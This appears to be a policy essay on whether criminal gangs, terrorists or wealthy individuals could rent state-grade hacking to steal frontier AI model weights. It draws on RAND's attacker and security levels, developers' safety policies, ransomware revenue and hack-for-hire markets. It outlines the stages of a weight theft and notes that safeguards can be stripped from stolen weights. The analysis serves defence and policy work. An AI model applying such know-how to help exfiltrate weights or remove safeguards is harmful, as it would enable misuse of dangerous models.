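# Can criminals and terrorists rent state-grade hacking to steal AI model weights?

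## The attackers that weight security against misuse is meant to stop

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on servers it controls, while customers send requests and receive answers. The developer can then filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without these controls.

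Some developers now plan for models that could help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons, and they publish rules on how well they will guard those models' weights. To prevent misuse, they usually plan against attackers of moderate means, such as criminal gangs or terrorist organisations. Stopping the intelligence services of powerful states requires a stricter standard, as does the separate goal of keeping a rival state from copying a national lead in AI.

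Markets for hacking tools and services complicate this choice. Companies sell surveillance software and undisclosed software flaws, officially to governments. Criminals sell each other access to networks they have already broken into, and some hackers work for hire. A non-state attacker (a person or group that neither belongs to a government nor acts on its orders) might therefore buy tools, skills or access that normally only an intelligence service or its contractors have. How much these purchases would help a group steal model weights depends first on what the theft requires.

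### The steps of a theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why weights are valuable to a thief. They are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a leading model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). That price applies only to machines large enough to hold the model, and leading models already took up terabytes in 2024, so a gang could not run a stolen one on an ordinary laptop.

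Theft also removes most of the safeguards. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them, and Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that someone with access to the weights can remove most safeguards. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, either. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

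An outside attacker has to get through five steps. The first is to get in, using a stolen password, a message that tricks an employee (social engineering), or an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. The first machine rarely holds the weights, so the attacker then moves through the network and gathers more passwords and permissions. The third step is to get read access to the weights, which a careful developer grants to few people and programs. The fourth is exfiltration, moving the copy out of the victim's network. RAND expects the size of the file to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The fifth is to run the model. An insider, someone with legitimate access who misuses it, may start at the second or third step.

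Few single tools cover more than one or two of these steps. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on guarding the research know-how behind models, notes that a real campaign typically chains several techniques, in sequence or in parallel. Experts consulted for the report judged that even amateurs could feasibly exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems or use social engineering, because these techniques rely on the defender's human and process failures. A group may therefore not need state-grade capability for the first step, but it is more likely to need it further in, where a serious developer puts its strongest barriers.

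### RAND's scale of attackers

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. With experts' advice, the researchers sorted attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. They then compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-ins. They included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts scored the feasibility of each vector for each category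 from 1 to 5.

RAND then used the scores to help set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each category of attacker. It generally placed a defence against a vector in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on that vector, then adjusted the result through further rounds of expert comment. For eight of the 38 vectors, the experts thought success was likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. These eight show the clearest difference between what a capable gang and a state can do, so it matters a good deal whether anyone sells the ability to carry them out.

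Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the 2024 study's category definitions. Each definition describes the most that an operation in that category can draw on.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
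| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major existing attack infrastructure, no prior access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications infrastructure |
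| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND's examples of OC3 attackers are world-renowned criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. RAND groups them because defending robustly against each takes a similar investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. OC4 covers many of the leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies, and the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations at that level a year.

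RAND also says that the title of each category is an example and the definition beneath it is what counts. The categories sort operations by their means, regardless of who runs them. If a criminal group had 100 specialists, a year, $10 million and the equivalent of state resources, its operation would belong in OC4. Placing criminals and terrorists in OC3 therefore assumes that they can't muster those means, which could stop being true if they can rent them on a market.

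RAND qualifies the matching levels of defence in a similar way, defining SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart" OC3 operations and SL4 as one that can likely thwart most OC4 operations. The feasibility scores behind these levels are for a single operation by the most capable kind of actor in the category, against an average technology company with only basic security. The chance that at least one operation succeeds rises with the number of attempts. To use invented numbers, twenty independent attempts with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

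RAND's scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, not calculated averages. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed about several attack vectors, including direct access to zero-days at scale. Zero-days are software flaws that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed, and a steady supply of them is among the things a rich buyer would most want.

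### The assumption and the case for it

The assumption is that protection against OC3 is enough to prevent misuse by non-state attackers. On RAND's scale, this means that SL3 is enough, and that a developer needs SL4 only if it also worries about states.

RAND's own examples support the assumption, since they place the best-known criminal groups and well-resourced terrorists in OC3. A second argument concerns who gains from a theft. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls for a standard named ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At this threshold, Anthropic is worried about how many more people could do such damage. The standard excludes attackers with the resources of a state because Anthropic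 expects its testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

In a note on the 2025 revision, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company also argues that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considers a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, more likely than theft to lead to such widespread use. If so, extra spending on weight security protects against the less likely route to misuse.

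Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that SL3 for research know-how is probably achievable within recognisable corporate structures, while SL4 and SL5 would reshape how an organisation works and might need government help. They expect security to conflict less with productivity for weights, which a developer can keep in one place. Still, requiring SL4 against every non-state attacker would place a heavy burden on a company to stop only a few of them.

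The argument about who gains looks weaker once hacking capability is for sale, because it assumes that a group able to break into a well-defended AI company already has the means to do catastrophic harm. That is plausible for a state-backed group, since its sponsor could also supply weapons scientists. It is much less plausible for a group that has rented its hackers. An intrusion contractor doesn't supply biologists, and the customer may want the model precisely to make up for having none.

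The argument about jailbreaks works well for a theft that stays within one gang, but it has a gap too. A thief who publishes the weights gives the unguarded model to many people at once, which is the situation Anthropic expects a jailbreak to produce. A developer can usually respond to a jailbreak by changing its safeguards, but once a model is public, as RAND points out, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

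### Who is in scope in current policies

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the ASL-3 security standard covers hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically. It also excludes roughly ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or support and can use zero-days to build new attack chains. Anthropic therefore concedes that about ten non-state attackers have more than moderate means, but argues that they do not matter for this risk.

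ASL-3 covers only some employees. Anthropic classes the risk from an insider as "basic" if that person has no access, standing or temporary, to the systems that process weights. An insider who has such access, or can request it, counts as "sophisticated" and falls outside the standard. RAND's OC3, by contrast, includes a senior member of the research team. ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names and address mostly the same attackers, but a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on protection against the people closest to the weights. Anthropic says it leaves these insiders out because the few employees who might be capable of theft do not significantly affect the level of risk. This reasoning covers employees who act on their own, but not an outside buyer who looks for one of them.

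Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that every frontier developer make a convincing case that its models do not much raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by individuals or fairly small groups, using either the product or stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is a more modest standard than the 2025 list.

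For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind, Anthropic describes the attacker as a well-resourced team, for example a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Such a team could outspend an OC3 operation if it put enough of its money into the theft. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect these models at a level "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible governance regime. Its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it states that it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry-wide recommendations. Its recommendation for these models therefore goes beyond the assumption, but its firm commitment does not have to.

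Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction from a lower base. In April, it published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new text raises the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors to RAND's SL2. The addition is substantial because RAND's SL2 does not consider insiders at all. The added attackers are largely those RAND puts in OC3, but the name still suggests less than the full SL3 package.

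OpenAI's position is harder to place on the scale. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes the kinds of safeguards the company expects to need and how it will confirm that they suffice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic asked OpenAI to discuss which threats and actors it does and does not plan to withstand, as Anthropic's policy does. Without this, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI means to stop a criminal group with bought zero-days. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the day before, cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra might reach the framework's Critical threshold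 for cybersecurity.

The Code of Practice for General Purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, also bears on these policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the open point about named attackers also matters to anyone reviewing OpenAI's security under the Code.

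### One scale, several things to buy

RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, number of staff, prior access and infrastructure, and that it combines these into a single scale for simplicity. It advises readers to find the category that fits best and adapt their defences where a particular threat differs from it. The simplification is reasonable for most attackers because the factors tend to increase together. An organisation that can employ 100 specialists for a year, for example, will usually also have infrastructure.

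An attacker that buys capabilities would not fit any row of the table. A ransomware gang may have money and capable staff but no zero-days. A terrorist organisation may have funds but almost no technicians, and a discontented engineer has access but little else. Each could try to buy a missing factor without acquiring the others. The policies have a similar problem. Anthropic's estimate of about ten excluded actors counts groups that can develop novel attack chains. A terrorist organisation that buys a chain hasn't developed one, so it is still among the attackers the standard is meant to stop, even though it has a capability that only excluded actors are assumed to have.

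Money also does not translate directly into a place on the scale. RAND warns against judging an attack by the price of its parts, such as an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser. A state that has already built its tools and infrastructure can reuse them, so each further operation costs it far less than the full price. The $10 million in the definition of OC4 is in addition to those existing tools and infrastructure. A gang with $10 million but without them is well short of OC4, which supports the assumption. But a commercial seller can spread its development costs over many customers, so a gang might pay less for a capability than it would cost to build. Some useful equipment is also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says can give full remote control of a device.

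SL3 is designed to withstand an attacker who gets past one barrier with a purchased zero-day. RAND tells defenders at this level to assume attackers with "unexpected access or capabilities", whether because they are insiders, hold zero-days or have studied the system for longer than its developers. SL3 therefore requires defence in depth, with several barriers so that the failure of one does not expose the weights. A buyer is harder to stop if they have new ways past every barrier and the skill to use them in the right order before anyone notices. RAND reflects this difference by listing the use of individual zero-days and direct access to zero-days at scale as separate attack vectors.

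### Five parts of an offensive capability

*A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (2021), from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, divides offensive cyber capability into five parts and considers who supplies them. This division helps in judging what a buyer has and lacks.

The first part is finding flaws and writing exploits for them. Zero-days are the most prized, but the Atlantic Council notes that most exploits in actual use target patched flaws, so they work only on systems that nobody has updated. The second part is malware, the software an attacker runs on a system once an exploit has given access. The third is command and control, the servers, domain names and accounts through which an attacker steers the malware and takes data out. The fourth is managing operations, which means choosing targets, organising people and planning for what goes wrong.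 The fifth is training and support.

Exploits and malware get most of the attention, and the Atlantic Council argues that this has hurt policy. Its example is Stuxnet, the worm attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet contained five zero-day exploits, but it also depended on close tailoring to the equipment at one site, testing, regular updates by its developers, and probably heavy collaboration between two intelligence services. A customer who bought only the five exploits would have had a small part of that operation.

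The same holds for stolen weights. An exploit may get an attacker in, and perhaps a step further. Malware and command and control help the attacker stay inside, move between systems and exfiltrate data. But someone must still work out which systems hold the weights, who has access to them and how to copy terabytes without setting off an alarm, which is operational management. A group with money but no technicians would find this part the hardest to judge, let alone supply.

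At least one government has bought management and training from outside contractors, as well as tools. The Atlantic Council describes how the United Arab Emirates set up a cyber surveillance agency in 2008 with the help of Good Harbor, an American consultancy. Good Harbor designed the agency's structure and hired American subcontractors to develop its covert networks and the training for prospective Emirati staff. Another American firm, CyberPoint, later expanded the agency's abilities. The whole effort took years, and the customer was a state with its own territory and laws.

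At least in 2021, a weak gang would have struggled to buy what it most needed, because the sellers who had it were the least open to such buyers. The Atlantic Council found that novel and effective tools were almost absent from the underground markets that anyone can enter, where many sellers are swindlers. Members who had earned trust traded new exploits in closed forums. Firms that sold complete intrusion services, as good as a government's own, dealt with accredited customers such as state agencies.

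The five parts leave out legal cover and the power to intercept communications infrastructure, both of which are in RAND's definition of OC4. They also leave out bribery and placing an accomplice on the staff, which RAND counts among its 38 vectors and which can spare an attacker much of the hacking.

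## Which criminal and terrorist groups could and would buy

A non-state attacker has to meet four conditions before buying help to steal a dangerous model. It needs $1 million to match RAND's budget for an OC3 operation, or $10 million for OC4, and must be able to lose that sum on a single attempt. It needs a motive to keep the model or sell it. It needs sellers of hacking help who will deal with it, whether or not they know who it is. It also needs machines with enough memory to run the stolen weights and someone who can set them up. A group that fails one condition probably won't go ahead alone, but it might find a partner.

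| Possible buyer | Money | Motive to hold a dangerous model | Sellers willing to deal | Means to run the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups | A handful could fund an OC4 budget; most could not fund OC3 | Extortion, resale, fraud and hacking; rarely mass harm | Yes, in criminal markets | Probably, on rented or hijacked machines |
| Drug cartels | Ample | Weak | Yes; some have hired hackers | Could hire them |
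| Terrorist organisations | From almost nothing to very large sums | Strong in some | Doubtful if the seller knows the customer | Usually weak without a state's help |
| Apocalyptic sects | Usually little, with at least one large exception | Potentially the strongest | Possible through front companies | Depends on whom the sect recruits |
| Wealthy individuals | Ample | Very rare | Possible through a company | Easy to rent |

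### What ransomware groups earn

Ransomware groups lock a victim's files, steal copies of them, or both, and then demand payment. Their income is easier to estimate than that of most criminals because investigators can trace many cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis, which traces these payments, counted about $820 million for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. It expected the total to reach $900 million as it identified more payments. Even if the groups had no other expenses, $820 million would cover only 82 operations at the OC4 budget, fewer than RAND thinks a single top cyber-capable nation can run in a year.

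Estimates of the total damage from cybercrime are much larger. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This total includes fraud against individuals, victims' clean-up costs and spending on defence, so it is a poor guide to what a gang can spend. The paper also warns that security vendors have an incentive to publish high estimates.

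A few groups take most of the ransom money. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, adds up the payments that financial institutions reported for each type of ransomware, which roughly corresponds to each group. The table below averages these totals over the three years. Its last column illustrates what the core group might keep after paying affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with its ransomware. It uses an invented share of one fifth of the average.

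| Group | Reported payments, 2022–2024 | Average per year | One fifth of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHV/BlackCat | $395.3 million | $132 million | $26 million |
| LockBit | $252.4 million | $84 million | $17 million |
| Black Basta | $137.7 million | $46 million | $9 million |
| Akira | $120.9 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| Medusa | $23.5 million | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| Phobos | $13.3 million | $4 million | $0.9 million |

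These figures may be too high because FinCEN includes attempted payments, or too low because it misses unreported ones. Some groups were active for only part of the period, so they made more in their best years than their annual average. Akira has grown since then. The November 2025 update to FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024) put its proceeds at about $244 million by late September 2025. Clop has extorted more than $500 million since 2021, according to SC Media. On these numbers, a handful of groups could pay for an operation at the OC4 budget from one good year's proceeds, and more could afford one at the OC3 budget.

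Most criminal groups earn far too little to pay for this. Trend Micro's *Unpacking the Structure of Modern Cybercrime Organizations* sorts criminal groups by staff and yearly revenue. Small groups have one to five people and earn under $500,000, medium ones have six to 49 people and earn up to $50 million, and large ones have at least 50 people and earn more than that. Small groups make up most of the criminal market, and one that spent a whole year's revenue on a single theft would have at most half the OC3 budget.

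The growing number of gangs does not mean that more of them are rich. In the third quarter of 2026, 117 ransomware brands claimed at least one victim, up from 91 in the previous quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The ten most active accounted for 49 per cent of victims, down from 71 per cent in the first quarter. In Spain, police arrested a 16-year-old suspected of being an operator of one brand, KillSec.

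A group's headcount is a weaker guide than its revenue to whether it could buy state-grade hacking. The security company Check Point analysed leaked chats from The Gentlemen, the second most active group that quarter, and found a core of about nine operators, according to @IT's *2026年上半期ランサムウェア動向まとめ アサヒを襲ったQilinが首位* (2026). Outside affiliates supplied the rest of its capacity. So even a group this small can be used to paying others for work it can't do itself.

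A group that has $10 million may also not want to spend it on attacking an AI company. Help Net Security reports an average ransom payment of just over $1 million for the third quarter and a median of $400,000. An OC3 budget is about one average payment, and an OC4 budget of $10 million is 25 median payments. A profit-seeking gang would spend that much on stealing weights only if it expected to earn more than it could from ordinary ransomware.

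### What a profit-seeking thief would do with weights

Extortion is the most obvious use, since the gangs already know how to do it. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ransomware built to encrypt about 180 types of file, including model checkpoints, which are saved copies of weights. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) quotes Sysdig's estimate that a victim would pay $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild each model. That suggests the victims would be ordinary companies with modest models, since a leading model costs far more to train. Encryption alone doesn't give the attacker a usable model, so the risk of misuse arises when a gang copies the weights and threatens to publish them.

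Such a threat could easily end in publication, because most victims now refuse to pay. Chainalysis estimates that 28 per cent paid in 2025. When the Berlin state government refused to pay 30 bitcoin, the Rhysida gang published about 5.8 terabytes of the government's data, Help Net Security reported. Gangs can therefore steal and publish data on the scale of a leading model's weights, at least from a less guarded victim. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake might be more willing to pay than most victims, but The Record notes that criminals often break their promises to delete what they stole.

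Thieves could also resell what they steal. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP offered about five gigabytes of source code from the French AI company Mistral for no more than $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to leak everything for free if none appeared within a week. The price may have been low because the files were source code rather than weights and, according to Mistral, its core code was unaffected. Still, the case shows that thieves will openly offer an AI company's secrets for sale.

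Criminals have also breached a company that hosts AI models. Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that investigators attributed the first to a well-known, financially motivated group. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, said nobody had yet identified the attackers in the second.

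Accounts of what happened to the models differ in detail. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks acknowledged an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, and Inc. Russia list model weights among the affected data. These were probably customers' adapted versions of open models, given the company's business, and "affected" does not necessarily mean that anyone copied them. The case is evidence that criminals get close to weights, but not that they can steal a frontier developer's closed model.

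Fireworks AI believes its attackers wanted money and may have planned to sell access to models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. In this trade, called LLMjacking, criminals hijack a company's paid access to a large language model and resell it. Greig cites Google's incident responders, who saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in one day and totals of $1 million for some victims.

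For a criminal who only wants cheap use of a strong model, hijacking someone else's access (LLMjacking) is better than stealing the weights. There is no huge file to exfiltrate, and the victim pays for the computing. But the provider's filters can still apply. LLMjacking therefore removes part of the commercial reason to steal weights, but the demand for a model without safeguards remains, and that demand matters most here.

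Fraudsters and hackers are part of that demand, since providers try to refuse the help they want. How much they would pay depends on how far closed models are ahead of those anyone can download, because a gang that gets enough from free models has little reason to fund an expensive theft. @IT reported that the administrator of The Gentlemen built the gang's management panel in about three days with coding help from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, models whose developers publish the weights.

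Mass harm, by contrast, usually brings a profit-seeking group no income and a lot of government attention. That attention hurts these groups. Reported ransomware payments fell from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, and FinCEN links the drop to police action against ALPHV and LockBit. LockBit never fully recovered, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was no longer among the ten most active groups.

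This restraint has limits. Several gangs said in early 2020 that they would spare hospitals, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) reports that this did not last. The report also cites a University of Minnesota study in which deaths among patients already in hospital rose by 35 to 41 per cent during a ransomware attack. Gangs evidently accept deaths as a side effect of making money. It seems reasonable to expect that they won't build biological weapons themselves, but much less safe to assume that they would refuse a customer who might.

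### Cartels and wealthy individuals

Drug cartels have the money, and some have hired hackers, but they have little reason to steal model weights. They need information about police, rivals and shipments, which they can get without an AI developer's weights. A model with few limits on chemistry might help them make synthetic drugs, but they can already employ chemists. They also have reason to avoid a mass-casualty attack, which would put at risk the customers, corrupt officials and banks they depend on.

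Unlike a typical terrorist cell, many wealthy individuals could spend $10 million, rent a few powerful servers and approach a security contractor through their own company, but hardly any would want a model for mass harm. The chance that any particular person would be such a buyer is therefore tiny, but the chance that one exists somewhere is harder to dismiss. A lone buyer with no technical staff would still find it difficult to judge the work of hired hackers.

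### The record of terrorist groups

A terrorist group can have plenty of money and still be weak at hacking. At its height in 2014 and 2015, Islamic State controlled cities and oilfields and could have paid for many operations at the OC4 budget, but the hacking done in its name remained modest.

The best-documented case is that of Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovan living in Malaysia. In 2015 he broke into an American retailer's server and picked out the details of about 1,300 US military and government personnel from its customer records. He passed them to Junaid Hussain, a British hacker in Islamic State, who published them as a list of targets. In 2016 a US court sentenced Ferizi to 20 years in prison. The intrusion required far less than state-grade capability, and Islamic State got the data from a sympathiser rather than buying it.

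Some attacks that looked like the work of terrorists are also poor evidence of what terrorists can do. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. Investigators later suspected Russian state hackers of using the name as cover, so counting the attack as Islamic State's work would overstate the group's abilities.

Hamas and Hezbollah have more organised hacking units. Israel's military has accused Hamas operators of posing as young women online to get soldiers to install spying apps, and in 2019 it bombed a building that it said housed Hamas's hackers. Security researchers have linked Hezbollah to a group known as Lebanese Cedar, which broke into web servers through flaws that already had patches available. These sustained espionage efforts suggest capable staff, but they relied on deception and on victims who had not updated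 their systems. Those methods would probably not be enough against a well-defended store of weights.

It is harder to establish how much states support such units. Grabosky's *Organised cybercrime and national security* describes a range of relationships between states and private hackers: ignorance, turning a blind eye, active sponsorship and formal collaboration. Grabosky notes that the degree of involvement usually remains obscure because both sides value deniability. Iran funds and arms Hezbollah and Hamas, and US officials have put its support for Hezbollah at about $700 million a year, but this doesn't establish that Iran shares its best hacking tools with either group. If it did, the group receiving them would have OC4 means without buying anything, and might be among the few state-backed groups that Anthropic's 2025 policy places outside the scope of the ASL-3 standard.

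A terrorist organisation without such a patron would have to find a seller. Criminal markets may be more open to it than they look. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes state-backed groups that buy malware and stolen passwords there as ordinary customers, partly to blend in with ordinary crime. If military intelligence can buy this way, a terrorist organisation's buyer probably can too. Infrastructure suppliers are no more selective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the same hosting and proxy networks serve criminals and state-linked spies. But a seller who learns that the customer is a terrorist has good reason to refuse, since a hacking offence can then bring a sentence like Ferizi's.

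Europol judged in 2018 that Islamic State sympathisers had shown they were willing to buy attack tools and services from the criminal underground, while their own skills appeared limited. That is evidence of demand for ordinary criminal tools. Neither that assessment nor the cases of Ferizi, Hamas and Hezbollah documents terrorists buying state-grade capability.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that no deal has happened, because buyer and seller would both want secrecy, and an intelligence service that discovered the deal might keep it secret to protect its sources. If each purchase had a one-in-three chance of becoming public, to use an invented figure, five purchases would all stay hidden about 13 per cent of the time, and a single purchase would stay hidden two times in three. The absence of known cases therefore counts against many deals, but only slightly against one or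 two. Terrorist groups like to claim spectacular attacks, which makes it less likely that they have carried out many in secret, but a group that had stolen weights for a weapons project would have good reason to stay quiet.

### Aum Shinrikyo, a sect that could pay

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any of these groups to meeting all four conditions, though decades before any AI model was worth stealing. It released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Common estimates put its spending on chemical weapons at about $30 million, three times the budget of an OC4 operation. Part of its income came from businesses, including a chain of computer shops.

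Aum Shinrikyo recruited science graduates and bought chemicals and equipment through front companies, so its suppliers did not need to sympathise with the sect or even know who they were selling to. It also had some access to technology firms. In 1994, members reportedly entered a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries research centre with help from an employee who belonged to the sect, and copied restricted files. In 2000, Japanese police found that software companies linked to Aum had done work for government agencies and dozens of large firms.

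Aum's biological programme matters even more for AI security. The sect tried and failed to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, partly because its members lacked the right expertise. A dangerous model might help to fill that kind of gap, so a group like Aum would have had a strong reason to want one. But Aum also spent heavily on a sarin plant that never achieved the mass production it was built for, and it could have wasted a hacking budget in the same way.

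One sect in several decades is not enough to estimate how common such groups are, and police now watch them more closely. But the case shows that a group can be both rich and fanatical.

### When the thief and the user are different people

A theft can also succeed when no single group meets all four conditions. A ransomware gang with the money, contacts and hackers could steal the weights and sell them to someone who wants to do mass harm. The buyer would not have to pay the full cost of the theft. TeamPCP asked $25,000 for Mistral's code, a small fraction of an OC3 budget. Weights would probably cost more, but a thief can sell the same file repeatedly, even if the advertisement promised otherwise.

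Stolen weights could also change hands without the thief's consent, because criminal groups rob each other. Help Net Security reported that ShinyHunters broke into Clop's leak site in September 2026 and claimed to have taken source code, internal logs and private keys. A gang that meant to keep stolen weights for its own use might guard them far less well than the developer had.

Some thieves would publish stolen weights for the prestige. Grabosky describes Drink or Die, a piracy group of about 65 technically skilled members in more than 12 countries, that mainly wanted recognition for being the first to release a perfect copy of a new product. A frontier model would attract a group like that. The group would have no interest in weapons, but it couldn't control who downloaded the file.

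The recipient would still need to run the model. At RAND's 2024 price for computing power, ten million tokens would cost under $50, if the group could get access to large enough machines. It could rent them under a false name or hijack someone else's, as the intruders at Fireworks did when they ran their own workload on the company's development machines. After a public leak, strangers might do much of the technical work. When Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, volunteers got the smaller versions running on laptops within weeks. A terrorist group with $30,000 and two competent technicians could not pay for the theft of a frontier model, but it might be able to use one that someone else stole.

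## Hired hackers

A group with money but no hackers can pay someone else to break in. In this trade, known as hack-for-hire, the operator chooses the tools, carries out the intrusion and hands over the results, so the client needs little technical knowledge. Hack-for-hire could therefore supply the management of an operation, which is the hardest part of an offensive capability for a weak group to build. But most documented jobs are break-ins to email accounts, which are much easier targets than a developer's weights.

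### How a job works

The client names a target and often supplies details that help the hacker deceive it. An intermediary may pass the order to the hacker, who breaks in and delivers a password, a copy of a mailbox or selected documents. TechRepublic's *The business of hackers-for-hire threat actors* describes private investigators acting as go-betweens, and hacking companies that use freelancers instead of their own employees. Clients pay either per account or a monthly fee.

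Reuters' *how mercenary hackers sway litigation battles* (2022) traces one job. In 2013 the security director of ViSalus, an American diet-shake company, hired a private detective for $10,000 a month to get information about a competitor. The detective brought in Sumit Gupta, a young computer security expert in India, who broke into the email accounts of the competitor's executives and sent back screenshots and passwords. The detective and the security director later pleaded guilty to computer crimes. Prosecutors also charged Gupta, but US authorities never caught him.

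An intermediary can also hide the client. *Dark Basin* (2020), a report by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes how law firms and investigators can stand between a client and the hackers, which gives the client deniability. A terrorist organisation could use the same arrangement to approach a seller who would otherwise refuse it. But each intermediary is another person who might cheat the client, keep a copy of the stolen data or talk to the police.

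Hired hackers fall roughly into three tiers, although some of them work in more than one.

| Tier | Usual customers | Usual targets | Published prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance account hijackers | Anyone who answers an advertisement | Personal email and social media accounts | Mostly under $500 per account |
| Firms serving litigants and companies | Private investigators and their clients | Mailboxes of lawyers, executives and critics | About $3,000 to $20,000 per mailbox |
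| Contractors to states | Government agencies | Ministries, companies and dissidents | $10,000 to $75,000 per mailbox at one Chinese contractor |

### Freelance account hijackers

Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues, in *Hack for Hire* (2019), tested the cheapest tier by buying from it. With Google's permission, they invented victims and gave each one a Gmail account full of adapted emails, a website on its own server, and an associate such as a spouse or co-worker. Logging in to an account required its password and a code that Google sent by text message. Posing as unconnected buyers, the researchers tried to hire 27 services to break into 34 of these accounts.

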